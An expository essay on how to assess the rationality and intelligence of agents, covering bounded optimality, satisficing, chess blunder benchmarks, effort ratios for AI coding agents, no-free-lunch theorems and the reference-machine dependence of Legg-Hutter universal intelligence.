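Russell and Subramanian's own proposal is *bounded optimality*, which applies to the agent's program and not to its single actions or calculations. A program determines what the agent calculates and when it stops, so any time it spends on deciding how to think counts against it. Let M be a machine with a certain speed and memory, and let E be a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of everything that happens when program l runs on M in E. The bounded-optimal program is then

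l_opt = the program l, among all those that can run on M, with the highest V(l, M, E)

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess against human grandmasters can hold any of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs, since its memory has about 67 million binary digits. None of these programs plays perfectly, but their number is finite, so at least one has the best expected result. Some program therefore always meets the standard of bounded optimality, which is not true of perfect rationality. A program that runs out of time loses the game, however good its next move would have been, so V already accounts for slowness.

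### The price of an hour

Suppose a driver's laptop has three planning programs. One returns a route of 101 km after 10 hours, another a route of 104 km after half an hour, and the third a route of 110 km at once. To compare them, the assessor can convert each hour of delay into extra kilometres and add them to the length of the route:

| Cost of an hour's delay | 101 km after 10 hours | 104 km after half an hour | 110 km at once |
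|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 101 | 104 | 110 |
| 5 km | 151 | 106.5 | 110 |
| 50 km | 601 | 129 | 110 |

A different program is best in each row. Russell and Subramanian prove that when delay has a fixed cost per hour and the agent can run procedures from a given list, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its time. In the example, the best program is the one with the lowest total.

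An approximate value for an hour, measured in kilometres, is often enough to identify the best search. The half-hour search saves 6 km compared with leaving at once, so it is worthwhile if an hour is worth less than 12 km. The ten-hour search saves another 3 km but takes another 9.5 hours, so it is worthwhile only if an hour is worth less than about 0.32 km. The half-hour search is therefore best when an hour is worth between about 0.32 and 12 km.

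The scores are more sensitive to the penalty for time. If each hour counts as 5 km, the program that answers at once scores 106.5/110 = 0.968 and the ten-hour program scores 106.5/151 = 0.705. If time is not counted, they score 0.918 and 1.

Sometimes the user's situation determines how much weight to give each minute of search. Russell and Subramanian give the example of keeping a taxi waiting, where the meter shows what each minute costs. If all that matters is arriving early and the driver averages 50 km per hour, an hour's delay is exactly as bad as an extra 50 km of driving. If the laptop plans next month's deliveries overnight, when nobody needs it, the weight is close to zero. An assessor who uses a different weight in these cases is wrong. But if the search uses up part of a free evening, and the driver has never considered what a free evening is worth, somebody has to choose the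 weight.

A deadline can remove the need to weigh search time against route length. If the driver has to leave in an hour and has nothing else to do until then, the best program is the one that finds the shortest route within that hour, which is the half-hour search.

### Stopping at good enough

Simon proposed that people *satisfice*, meaning that they search until they find an option that meets a preset *aspiration level*. This can be the best thing to do when searching takes a lot of time or other resources, even though it may miss the best option.

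Suppose the driver can look up routes one at a time. Their lengths are equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 200 km, and each look-up takes as long as driving 2 km. If the shortest route so far is 130 km, the next one has a 30 per cent chance of being shorter, and would then save 15 km on average. The expected saving is 4.5 km, so another look-up is worthwhile. At 110 km, the expected saving is 10 per cent of 5 km, or 0.5 km, which is less than the 2 km the driver could cover during the look-up. At 120 km, the expected saving is 20 per cent of 10 km, which is exactly 2 km.

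The best rule is therefore to take the first route of 120 km or less. On average, this takes five look-ups, equivalent to 10 km of driving, and leads to a route of 110 km, for a total of 120 km. A driver who looked up 50 routes and took the shortest would travel about 102 km, but the look-ups would be equivalent to another 100 km, for a total of about 202 km. If each look-up were equivalent to only 0.5 km, the best aspiration level would be 110 km.

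Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, cite a proof that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for certain problems where information is costly. Russell and Subramanian have reservations about Simon's approach because it optimises only the aspiration level and leaves the rest of the agent's design fixed. A different search method might do better than the existing one, whatever stopping rule the existing one uses.

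### When the deadline is unknown

To show what a better design can gain, Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the machine must finish with each one before the next arrives. The designer has 40 neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. The machine can run several in turn on the same letter. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer of the best network that has finished, or rejects the current letter if none has.

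The real sorting machine that inspired the simulation used a single network. The simulation compared single networks with sequences of networks on the same hardware, using a measure of performance that combined accuracy, speed and the share of letters rejected. Both designs performed best at six letters a minute, where the best sequence scored about 7 per cent higher than the best single network. A sequence starts with a fast network, which provides an answer in case the next letter comes early, and a slower one improves on that answer if there is time. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. Scoring accuracy alone would have favoured the slowest network, even though it would seldom have finished before the next letter arrived.

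The winning sequence is the best the designer can build from those 40 networks, but not necessarily the best program that could run on the machine.

### Measuring the shortfall in computing speed

Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, because a machine that is twice as fast halves every running time. Russell and Subramanian define a version of their standard with the same tolerance. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be a version of M that is k times as fast. Program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are constants k and n₀ such that

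V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀

On all sufficiently hard problems, the program does at least as well as any rival if its machine is faster by a constant factor. The definition allows a faster machine rather than more time because these programs determine when they stop.

The smallest k that works for a program measures its shortfall in computing speed instead of utility. Suppose one program finds the 101 km route in 10 hours and a rival finds the same route in 5. If each hour counts as 5 km, their totals are 151 and 126 km, and the slower program scores 126/151 = 0.834 against its rival. If each hour counts as 1 km, it scores 106/111 = 0.955. However much an hour counts, the slower program would be exactly as good as its rival on a machine twice as fast, so two assessors who disagree about the value of time can agree that k is 2.

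Some programs have no such factor. The one that returns the 110 km route at once would return the same route on a faster machine. If an hour of searching counts as 5 km, no increase in speed would bring that program's total down to the 106.5 km of the half-hour search.

A similar argument shows that the loss from not knowing the deadline is limited. Suppose the driver may have to leave at any moment. The laptop can run the best program for a one-minute deadline, then the best ones for 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, always keeping the best route found. If the driver has to leave after 50 minutes, the ideal choice would have been the best program for a 50-minute deadline. The 64-minute program is at least as good, and running every program up to that one takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 minutes. A laptop four times as fast finishes them all in just under 32 minutes, before the driver has to leave.

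Four times the speed is always enough. The first deadline in the series that is at least as long as the available time is less than twice that time, and all the deadlines up to and including it add up to less than twice that deadline. When the cost of time is known in advance, the program also needs an aspiration level to determine when to stop.

The definition sets no limit on k or n₀. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program unless k were enormous. A large n₀ can also make the property irrelevant in practice, because every problem anyone needs to solve may have complexity below n₀.

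### Deciding how long to deliberate

An old objection to counting the time spent thinking is that it leads to an infinite regress. Suppose each hour counts as 5 km and the driver needs an hour to work out which of the three planning programs to run. The total for the half-hour search is then 111.5 km, and the driver would have done better to take the 110 km route without comparing the programs. To know this in advance, the driver would have to estimate the value of the comparison, which also takes time that must be counted, and so on.

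Bounded optimality stops the regress because the agent only has to run a good program, not find the best one. A driver who habitually uses the half-hour search for long trips gets the total of 106.5 km without comparing anything. Lieder and Griffiths similarly hold that evolution, learning and childhood development have already given people good ways of making most everyday decisions, so a person can usually rely on a simple rule.

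Evolution and learning have limits too, so Lieder and Griffiths do not expect these rules to be perfect. They report an objection by Davis and Marcus that a serious theory of this kind must assume people always make the best trade-off between effort and the quality of the decision. Lieder and Griffiths reply that finding the best trade-off every time would be even harder than making the best decision every time. Someone who uses their mind as well as possible will therefore sometimes decide too quickly and sometimes think for too long. So a single bad trade-off, like a single lucky route, is weak evidence of how rational someone is.

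The assessor still has to find the best program, or at least its value, to calculate a score. The assessor has more time than the driver, but the task may be too hard.

### Finding the best program

Nobody can test 2 to the power of 67 million chess programs to find the best one, and Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve beyond simple designs. In *Gerd Gigerenzer’s Rationality for Mortals*, Collins summarises the psychologist's related point that optimising under constraints can be even harder than optimising without them.

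An assessor can put limits on the unknown best program's total, just as on the length of an unknown shortest route. Suppose the shortest route is 100 km. Even a program that returned it at once would total 100 km, so no total can be lower. If each hour of search adds 5 km, the half-hour search shows that a total of 106.5 km is possible. The best program's total is therefore between 100 and 106.5 km, and the program that returns the 110 km route at once scores between 100/110 = 0.909 and 106.5/110 = 0.968. The lower limit is its ordinary ratio score. Counting search time can only raise the score of a program that answers instantly, because other programs may need time to find a shorter route.

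Perfect rationality would remove the need to search for a best program, but it is infeasible even for some decisions with only two options. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) studies a decision-maker who knows how a signal is generated and, after seeing it, must choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Under a standard assumption about computation, no fast program can always choose that action unless one action is best in every possible state of the world.

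Suppose a driver must choose between a bridge and a detour after reading a traffic report from a program whose code is public. The bridge earns the driver 10 euros if it is open and 2 if it is closed, and the detour always earns 8. A driver who ignores the report and takes the detour always gets at least 8/10 = 0.8 of the best expected earnings. Liu's second theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no fast deterministic program for choosing the route can guarantee more than 0.8 after every report from every possible reporting program.

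The proof relies on reporting programs that hide the answer to a hard logical puzzle in a report. Most real traffic reports are much easier to interpret, so a driver who ignores them would do badly compared with other drivers. But for the hardest reports, no fast program can guarantee more than 0.8, so it would be odd to call a driver who does no better one-fifth irrational.

### Choosing the limits

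If the assessor can choose the limits freely, any procedure can be optimal. Suppose someone defends the 110 km route by limiting the laptop to one second of running time. Only the program that answers at once meets this limit, so it scores 1. The ten-hour program would also score 1 if it were the only program on the laptop.

For a computer, this is mostly a matter of fact, because anyone can measure its speed and memory. It is less clear which parts of the software belong to the machine and which to the program the assessor is judging. For people, this is much harder. Lieder and Griffiths agree with their critics that when a person does worse than the ideal, the cause may be a poor strategy, limited mental resources or both, and that behaviour alone often does not show which.

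Their method, *resource-rational analysis*, looks for the mental strategy that maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

The researcher specifies the problem a person has to solve, lists the available mental operations and their costs, works out the best strategy, and compares its predictions with how people behave. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions about the problem or the costs and tries again.

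This method is a sensible way to discover how the mind works but a poor test of rationality. A researcher who keeps adjusting the costs until the best strategy matches the behaviour will always find that people are doing their best. Lieder and Griffiths accept that the method cannot prove people rational and say that this was never its purpose. To stop researchers from inventing limits to excuse behaviour, they require evidence for each limit, either from earlier findings or from new tests.

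Once the limits are settled independently, people can fail the test. In one type of experiment, participants earn points for correctly judging whether more dots are moving left or right. Answering faster leaves time for more judgements but causes more mistakes. Researchers calculated how much evidence a person should gather before each answer to earn the most points per second. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people gather more than this and so answer too slowly, although critics of human judgement more often accuse people of deciding too quickly.

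### Gigerenzer's objection to optimising

In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) objects to treating rationality as optimisation, with or without constraints. He argues that optimisation is impossible in two common situations. One is uncertainty, where nobody can list everything that might happen, as when a firm launches a new kind of product. The other is intractability, as in chess, where the rules are known but neither people nor computers can calculate the best move. He points out that L. J. Savage, who provided the axioms for maximising subjective expected utility, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory in such situations.

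Gigerenzer's alternative is *ecological rationality*, which judges a rule of thumb by how well it works in the environment where people use it. He takes the idea from Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Gigerenzer says he introduced the new term because other researchers had taken over Simon's term "bounded rationality" to mean optimisation under constraints.

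The intractability objection is stronger against type II rationality than against bounded optimality. A chess program can be the best available for its machine without calculating an optimal move, and may well consist of rules of thumb. Bounded optimality also depends on the environment by definition, and Lieder and Griffiths call their own standard a version of ecological rationality.

Uncertainty is a more serious problem, because the definition of V(l, M, E) requires a list of environments with a probability for each, and nobody has such a list for a new kind of product. Lieder and Griffiths allow for limited knowledge by averaging over the environments that are consistent with a person's information, but somebody still has to specify those environments. Without a list, an assessor can compare firms' rules for launching products by waiting to see which led to higher profits. This comparison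 can't produce a ratio score, because that requires a figure for the best possible rule.

### Chess mistakes and the difficulty of the position

Chess is intractable as a whole, but computers have solved all positions with only a few pieces left. They start from finished games and work backwards, recording whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw with best play. The resulting *tablebase* lets us compare human decisions with perfect ones.

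Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase for positions with up to six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million moves by amateurs playing online and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players. They left out positions that were already lost because no move can make them worse.

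The best predictor of a blunder was the share of the available moves that were blunders, which is also the chance that a random move would be one. Anderson and colleagues found that players behave roughly as if each sound move were a fixed number of times as likely as each blunder. This number was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. The blunder rates implied by these figures are:

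| Share of moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

An amateur in an easy position therefore makes fewer mistakes than a grandmaster in a difficult one. Among amateurs, raising the share of blunders by 20 percentage points had a larger effect than 600 rating points, a gap at which the stronger player almost always wins.

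To compare the influence of difficulty, skill and time, Anderson and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a player had blundered. They used equal numbers of blunders and sound moves, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The program was right 75 per cent of the time when given only the difficulty of the position, 55 per cent when given only the two players' ratings, and 53 per cent when given only the time left. Skill mattered more when they compared players in exactly the same position, where the player's rating alone gave an accuracy of 62 per cent.

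A player's raw blunder rate therefore largely measures the positions the player faced. Using random play as the baseline reduces this effect but does not remove it. If half the available moves are blunders, the amateurs avoid (50 − 6.3)/50 = 87 per cent of the blunders a random player would make. If nine tenths are blunders, they avoid only (90 − 37.5)/90 = 58 per cent.

Time spent was also a poor guide to the quality of a decision. In three-minute games, the blunder rate rose sharply when a player had almost no time left, but having more than about ten seconds left made little further difference. Moves that took longer were blunders more often, even in identical positions, probably because players think for longer when they don't know what to do. An assessor who rewarded long deliberation would therefore have tended to give higher marks to worse moves.

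Perfect play also ignores the opponent's limits. If two moves both lead to a draw with best play, the tablebase rates them equally, even when most opponents would answer one of them wrongly. That move would be better under bounded optimality, which measures a program by its results against the opponents it actually meets.

*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) replaces the perfect benchmark with a limited one, comparing each human move with the choice of a chess engine about as strong as the player. This benchmark is closer to what a person could have achieved, but the result depends on which engine the researcher considers comparable, whereas everyone who uses a tablebase gets the same answer.

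### How much effort an AI agent wastes

A different approach is to require a correct result and then measure how much effort it took. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, do this for AI agents that edit software. Their example is an agent that has to replace one icon on a web page and spends several minutes re-reading the whole project first. They define

effort ratio = (actual cost − least sufficient cost) ÷ least sufficient cost

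A ratio of 0 means that the agent wasted nothing, and a ratio of 4 means that it used five times the resources it needed. The ratio applies only to successful attempts, because an agent that gives up at once uses few resources but is useless.

The cost is a weighted total of the seconds taken, the text processed, the agent's tool calls, and the files it reads in full. In the icon task, the least sufficient cost is 6.0. Reading everything first costs 66.8, for an effort ratio of 10.1, while estimating the size of the task first costs 9.5, for a ratio of 0.59.

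Yin and Feng simulated four strategies on 121 editing tasks:

| Strategy | Tasks solved | Average effort ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file, then edit | 100% | 12.9 |
| Follow a fixed routine of searching and editing | 66.9% | 1.29 |
| Read the files that a search finds and follow their links | 100% | 1.21 |
| Estimate the size of the task, and look further only if the edit fails | 100% | 0.55 |

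Reading everything used about 14 times the necessary resources on average. The second strategy failed every task in the hardest group, which is why the success rate has to be reported with the ratio.

The weights that combine seconds, text, tool uses and files are a choice, like the price of an hour in the driver's example. Yin and Feng tried 4,000 other sets of weights, and in 99.8 per cent of them the last strategy still had the lowest weighted total of any strategy that solved every task. The choice of weights therefore rarely changes which strategy comes first, although it does change the size of each ratio.

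The simulation shows how strategies differ, but it does not measure how wasteful real agents are, because it involves no language model. A small test with GPT-4o, by then an old model, found much less waste. Even when told to read everything first, the model opened only one to four of the ten files in a project. When told to estimate first, it processed 18 per cent less text than when told to read everything, and 4 per cent less than with a standard routine. The test had only five tasks with three attempts at each, so the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

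The least sufficient cost also assumes knowledge the agent lacks. In 18 of the simulated tasks, the instructions sounded simple, but the edit also required changing a file that a plain search would miss. The reference solution follows the links between files in these tasks and skips that step in the easy ones. An agent that cannot tell the two kinds of task apart beforehand must either check some links unnecessarily or risk a failed first attempt. Even a bounded-optimal agent may therefore have an average effort ratio above 0, and nobody has calculated how far above.

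## Choosing test problems and averaging over them

Yin and Feng's effort ratios are averages over 121 editing tasks, and a different list of tasks would have given different averages. A score for one run on one instance describes only that result, so an assessor judging the procedure also needs a set of instances and a rule for combining the scores.

One instance is never enough, because a procedure can do well on it without searching. A program that prints the same route whatever map it receives has a ratio score of 1 on any map where that route is the shortest. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves a general version of this for agents that act in an environment and receive rewards. If the agent and environment are both deterministic, an imitator that repeats the agent's recorded actions in order, ignoring everything it observes, earns the same total reward in that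 environment.

### Averages and worst cases

Suppose two procedures, A and B, have these ratio scores on a trip across town and a trip over the mountains:

| Procedure | Town trip | Mountain trip | Plain average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.795 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.765 | 0.75 |

A wins on the plain average, but B wins on the worst case. A weighted average can favour either. If the town trip has weight w and the mountain trip has weight 1 − w, A gains 0.21w relative to B in town and loses 0.15(1 − w) in the mountains. A therefore wins only if w is more than 0.15/0.36 ≈ 0.417.

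The plain average also involves a choice, since it weights short and long trips equally. If the shortest routes are 10 km in town and 100 km over the mountains, A drives 10.1 + 166.7 = 176.8 km and B drives 12.8 + 133.3 = 146.2 km. A firm that pays for fuel should prefer B, although A has the higher average score.

Comparing procedures by their worst case requires no weights, but it discards every score except the lowest. If the assessor adds a trip on which both procedures score 0.50, they tie. A guarantee over all possible instances, like the 0.5 for vertex cover, removes the need to choose instances but may be far below what the procedure usually achieves.

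Counting wins is another option, but it may not produce a winner. Suppose the order from best to worst is ABC in town, BCA in the mountains and CAB on the coast. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two trips out of three.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that all rules based only on rankings have some such defect. Suppose a rule combines finitely many rankings of three or more candidates, respects any preference that all the rankings share, and orders two candidates only by how the rankings order those two. Then a single ranking, the "dictator", always prevails. Alexander applies this theorem by treating each test environment as a voter on which of two agents is more intelligent. A dictator would mean judging agents by a single environment, where an imitator can match any agent.

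Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages, because they use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. But an assessor who averages has to assume that a gain of 0.1 in town is comparable to a gain of 0.1 in the mountains. These issues don't matter if one procedure does better than another on every problem, because it then does better on any weighted average and in the worst case.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

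An assessor might try to avoid selecting problems by including every possible one with equal weight. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search procedures then have the same average performance. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- There are finitely many options and finitely many possible values. The set of problems contains every way of assigning a value to each option, and all of these count equally.
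- The procedure learns about a problem only by trying an option and receiving its value, and it never tries the same option twice.
- Performance depends only on the values received after a given number of tries. Computing time does not count.

Suppose there are three roads, to the north, the south and the coast, and each is either 100 or 200 km long. That makes eight possible maps. A procedure looks up the lengths of two roads and takes the shorter one. One procedure always looks up the north and south roads. Another starts with the north road, then looks up the south road if the north road is short and the coast road if it is long. Each procedure takes a 200 km road on two of the eight maps and a 100 km road on the other six, so each averages 125 km.

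The proof is a matter of counting. Suppose a procedure sees a length of 200 km and then another of 200 km. Its own rule determines where it looks first, and the length it finds there determines where it looks next. Those two lengths are now settled, and the remaining road can have either length, so exactly two maps produce this result. The same is true of any procedure and any pair of lengths. In general, with |X| options and |Y| possible values,

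number of problems that produce a given sequence of m values = |Y|^(|X| − m)

This number does not depend on the procedure, so every procedure gets the same results equally often, though on different problems. Wolpert and Macready extend the theorem to procedures that choose at random.

Every procedure therefore has the same worst case and the same median, so replacing the average with another summary of the results does not help. The procedures also tie on the ratio score, even though it depends on the best road, which a procedure may not have looked up. In the example, every procedure scores 1 on seven maps and 0.5 on one, for an average of 0.9375.

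Procedures can still differ when we compare them one problem at a time. Wolpert and Macready point out that one procedure might beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and never lose by as much, if many narrow losses offset those wins.

### What the theorem implies for real problems

The theorem implies that, on average over all possible functions, a procedure that tries to go uphill finds low points as well as one that tries to go downhill. This is because nearly all the functions in the average have no pattern, so the height at one point gives no information about the height next to it. The result sounds absurd because we picture landscapes with slopes. Wolpert (2020) writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorems "in no sense" advocate giving all problems equal weight.

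A later version of the theorem shows exactly which sets of problems produce the tie. A set is *closed under permutation* if reassigning the values of any problem in it among the options gives another problem in the set. When the problems in a set have equal weights, all procedures tie on every measure of performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extend this to unequal weights. All procedures then tie only if any two problems with the same values in a different arrangement have the same weight.

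Few realistic sets of problems meet this condition. Suppose a set contains only landscapes in which neighbouring points differ in height by at most 1 metre. One such landscape has five points in a row with heights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres. Rearranging the heights as 0, 4, 1, 3 and 2 breaks the limit, so the set is not closed under rearrangement. Igel and Toussaint prove that sets defined by a limit on steepness or on the number of local minima are generally not closed. Closed sets are also rare among all possible sets. If each of four options has the value 0 or 1, there are 16 possible functions, and by their formula only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of these functions are closed.

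When a set is not closed, some procedure does better than another on some measure, but the theorem does not identify the better procedure. Wolpert and Macready stress that the designer has to know what a pattern is and use it, because its existence alone cannot justify a particular procedure. They suggest that decades of research on the travelling-salesman problem have produced procedures that suit the kinds of instances researchers care about.

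Many practical methods also fall outside the theorem's assumptions. Branch and bound, for example, uses the structure of the problem as well as the values of complete options. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that procedures which may try the same option twice also fail to meet the conditions for a tie. An assessor can therefore expect real differences between procedures, but the choice of test problems affects which one performs best. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026), 24 fixed orders of trying the options had the same mean efficiency on one class of functions, as the theorem predicts. The paper concludes that building a benchmark is part of designing an algorithm, not "neutral preprocessing".

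### Every computable environment, weighted by simplicity

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) try to avoid selecting test problems by averaging an agent's performance over every environment that a computer program can describe. There are infinitely many such environments, so the weights cannot all be equal, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones.

In each environment, the agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards, and the total reward is never more than 1. Let V(π, μ) be the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a *reference machine*, a fixed computer that can run any program. The agent's *universal intelligence* is then

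Υ(π) = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Each additional bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

The weights express *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for 10 as part of intelligence, so they want a test that rewards it on average, even if it sometimes leads to failure.

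The measure ranks some simple agents as one would hope. An agent that records which actions led to rewards scores higher than one that acts at random, and higher than the chess computer Deep Blue, which can only play chess. The agent with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, an ideal agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, using the simplicity weights as its initial probabilities. No program can compute K for every environment, so no one can run AIXI or calculate universal intelligence exactly.

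Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) proved in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that weighting test problems by simplicity breaks the tie between search procedures when there are enough options. But the benefit is limited, because the average number of tries needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of options.

The obstacle is functions that are simple but hard to search. Suppose one option out of 1,000 has the value 1 and the rest have the value 0. A program that describes this function needs about 10 bits for the position of the 1, plus a fixed number of bits for the rest. A typical function that assigns 0 or 1 to each option takes about 1,000 bits. The simple function therefore has far more weight, but if the 1 is equally likely to be anywhere, every procedure needs 500.5 tries on average to find it. Everitt and colleagues add that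 the proportion of options a procedure must try could be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so large practical differences between procedures remain possible.

### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter write that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". On the same page, they concede that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine.

A compiler translates a program written for one machine so that it can run on another. Changing the machine therefore lengthens the shortest program for any environment by at most the length of the compiler. If the compilers in both directions are each 10 bits long, no environment's weight changes by more than a factor of 1,024.

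Much smaller changes can reverse a ranking. Suppose the town trip and the mountain trip are the only environments, and their shortest programs are 20 and 21 bits long. The town trip then has two thirds of the weight, and A beats B by 0.86 to 0.77. On another machine, where the lengths are 21 and 20 bits, the town trip has one third of the weight, and B beats A by 0.76 to 0.73.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be almost as large as the scale allows. Their proof uses a *dogmatic prior*, a set of initial probabilities that makes AIXI obey an arbitrary rule. It works as follows, with rewards scaled so that the value of any course of action is between 0 and 1:

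1. Pick any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "always do nothing". Start from the ordinary mixture, which contains every computable environment with its simplicity weight.
2. Construct a "hell" environment. It behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent obeys the rule, but after the first disobedient action every reward is 0 for ever.
3. Form a new mixture, with a weight of 0.5 on the hell environment and 0.005 on the ordinary mixture. (The weights do not have to add up to 1.) Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new mixture is as universal as the old one. It corresponds to a different reference machine.
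4. While the agent obeys, the hell environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations with the same probabilities. Nothing the agent sees can therefore change the odds between them, which stay at 100 to 1.
5. Disobedience earns nothing in the hell environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected value is at most 1/101, or 0.0099. If obedience has an expected value above 0.01, AIXI obeys.

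AIXI could discover that the threat is empty only by disobeying, which it never does. Small enough weights for the ordinary mixture make AIXI follow the rule for as long as the rewards matter.

If the rule scores close to the bottom on the original measure, so does AIXI built with the new reference machine. But this AIXI has the highest possible score on the measure that uses the new machine. A program that just follows the rule behaves almost identically, so it scores close to the top on that measure. The rule can be to do nothing, so for some reference machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent behaviour possible.

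One can also keep AIXI fixed and change only the measure. For example, a measure could give 99 per cent of its weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. AIXI would then score at most 0.01, while the best agents would score at least 0.99.

An assessor also cannot avoid the choice of weights by looking for an agent that does at least as well as another in every environment. Leike and Hutter prove that this never settles a comparison across all computable environments. If a rival earns more than some agent in one environment, the two must act differently at some point, and another environment rewards the agent and punishes the rival at the first such point.

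Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". The definition leaves the choice of machine to the assessor. Once the assessor has chosen one, each agent has a definite score, even if nobody can compute it.

### Attempts to repair the measure

An obvious objection is that the machines in these proofs are contrived. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and hope the examples will help others define a natural one.

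In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a stable probability distribution over universal machines that would show which were the most natural. He based his approach on how easily the machines simulate one another, with shorter compilers making a simulation more probable, but no such distribution exists.

Another proposal is to accept only machines with short compilers to and from some standard machine. This restricts the dogmatic prior only partly. With the weights used above, programs for the ordinary machine need at most 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. The compiler in the other direction has to contain the rule that AIXI obeys, so a limit on its length excludes complicated rules more easily than "always do nothing". As Leike and Hutter point out, somebody also has to choose the standard machine.

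The reference machine matters less for pure prediction than for choosing actions. A predictor that uses simplicity weights makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence of digits, and changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant. The predictor finds out about its mistakes because it sees each digit whatever it predicted, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can keep predicting only a third of binary digits correctly, fewer than it would by tossing a coin.

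One can make an agent explore more, as Tor Lattimore did with BayesExp. Its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. But it has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous, and it may end up in a trap where even the best available action earns little. Exploration also changes only the agent, so the measure still needs weights.

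Alexander replaces the weights with a vote among infinitely many environments. With infinitely many voters, Arrow's theorem no longer forces a dictator, and Alexander uses a *free ultrafilter* to determine which sets of environments are large enough to win. Free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can construct a specific one, and different ones can give different results.

The search for a natural machine is the most promising of these replies, because the proofs do not show how much rankings would differ between ordinary programming languages. But they establish that including every computable environment and preferring simple ones is not enough to determine a ranking.

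### A measure for one environment at a time

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoid weighting all environments by asking how well an agent acts in the one where people use it. Their measure is a difference, like regret, and applies to each action separately:

rational value loss = value of the best action − value of the action taken

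The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts perfectly. Suppose a driver at a junction can reach the destination in 60 km by turning left or 66 km by turning right. Turning right has a loss of 6 km. If a later wrong turn adds another 4 km, the regret for the whole trip is 10 km, the sum of the two losses. In general, the expected losses over all the steps add up to the ordinary regret, so the measure shows which decisions were responsible for it.

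Qian and colleagues call the expected total loss in use the *expected rational value risk*. They compare it with the average total loss during training, and call the difference between the two the *rational risk gap*. They split the gap into two parts:

- The *extrinsic* part comes from differences between the training environment and the environment of use. Its upper limit depends on how much the starting situations and the effects of actions have changed. More training does not reduce this limit.
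- The *intrinsic* part comes from the algorithm's own difficulty in generalising from a limited number of training runs. Its upper limit rises with the flexibility of the functions the algorithm can learn, because more flexible functions can fit accidents of the training data.

The experiments used a Deep Q-Network, a standard algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, on two small simulated tasks. In Taxi, the agent has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. In Cliff Walking, it has to cross a grid without stepping off a cliff. During training, but not during testing, the environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one.

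With random actions 10 per cent of the time in training, Qian and colleagues measured these gaps, averaged over five runs. *L2 regularisation* penalises large numerical weights in the network, which makes the functions it learns less flexible:

| Version | Taxi | Cliff Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 35.34 ± 22.91 | 206.67 ± 26.50 |
| With L2 regularisation of strength 0.001 | 15.07 ± 5.71 | 150.13 ± 18.08 |

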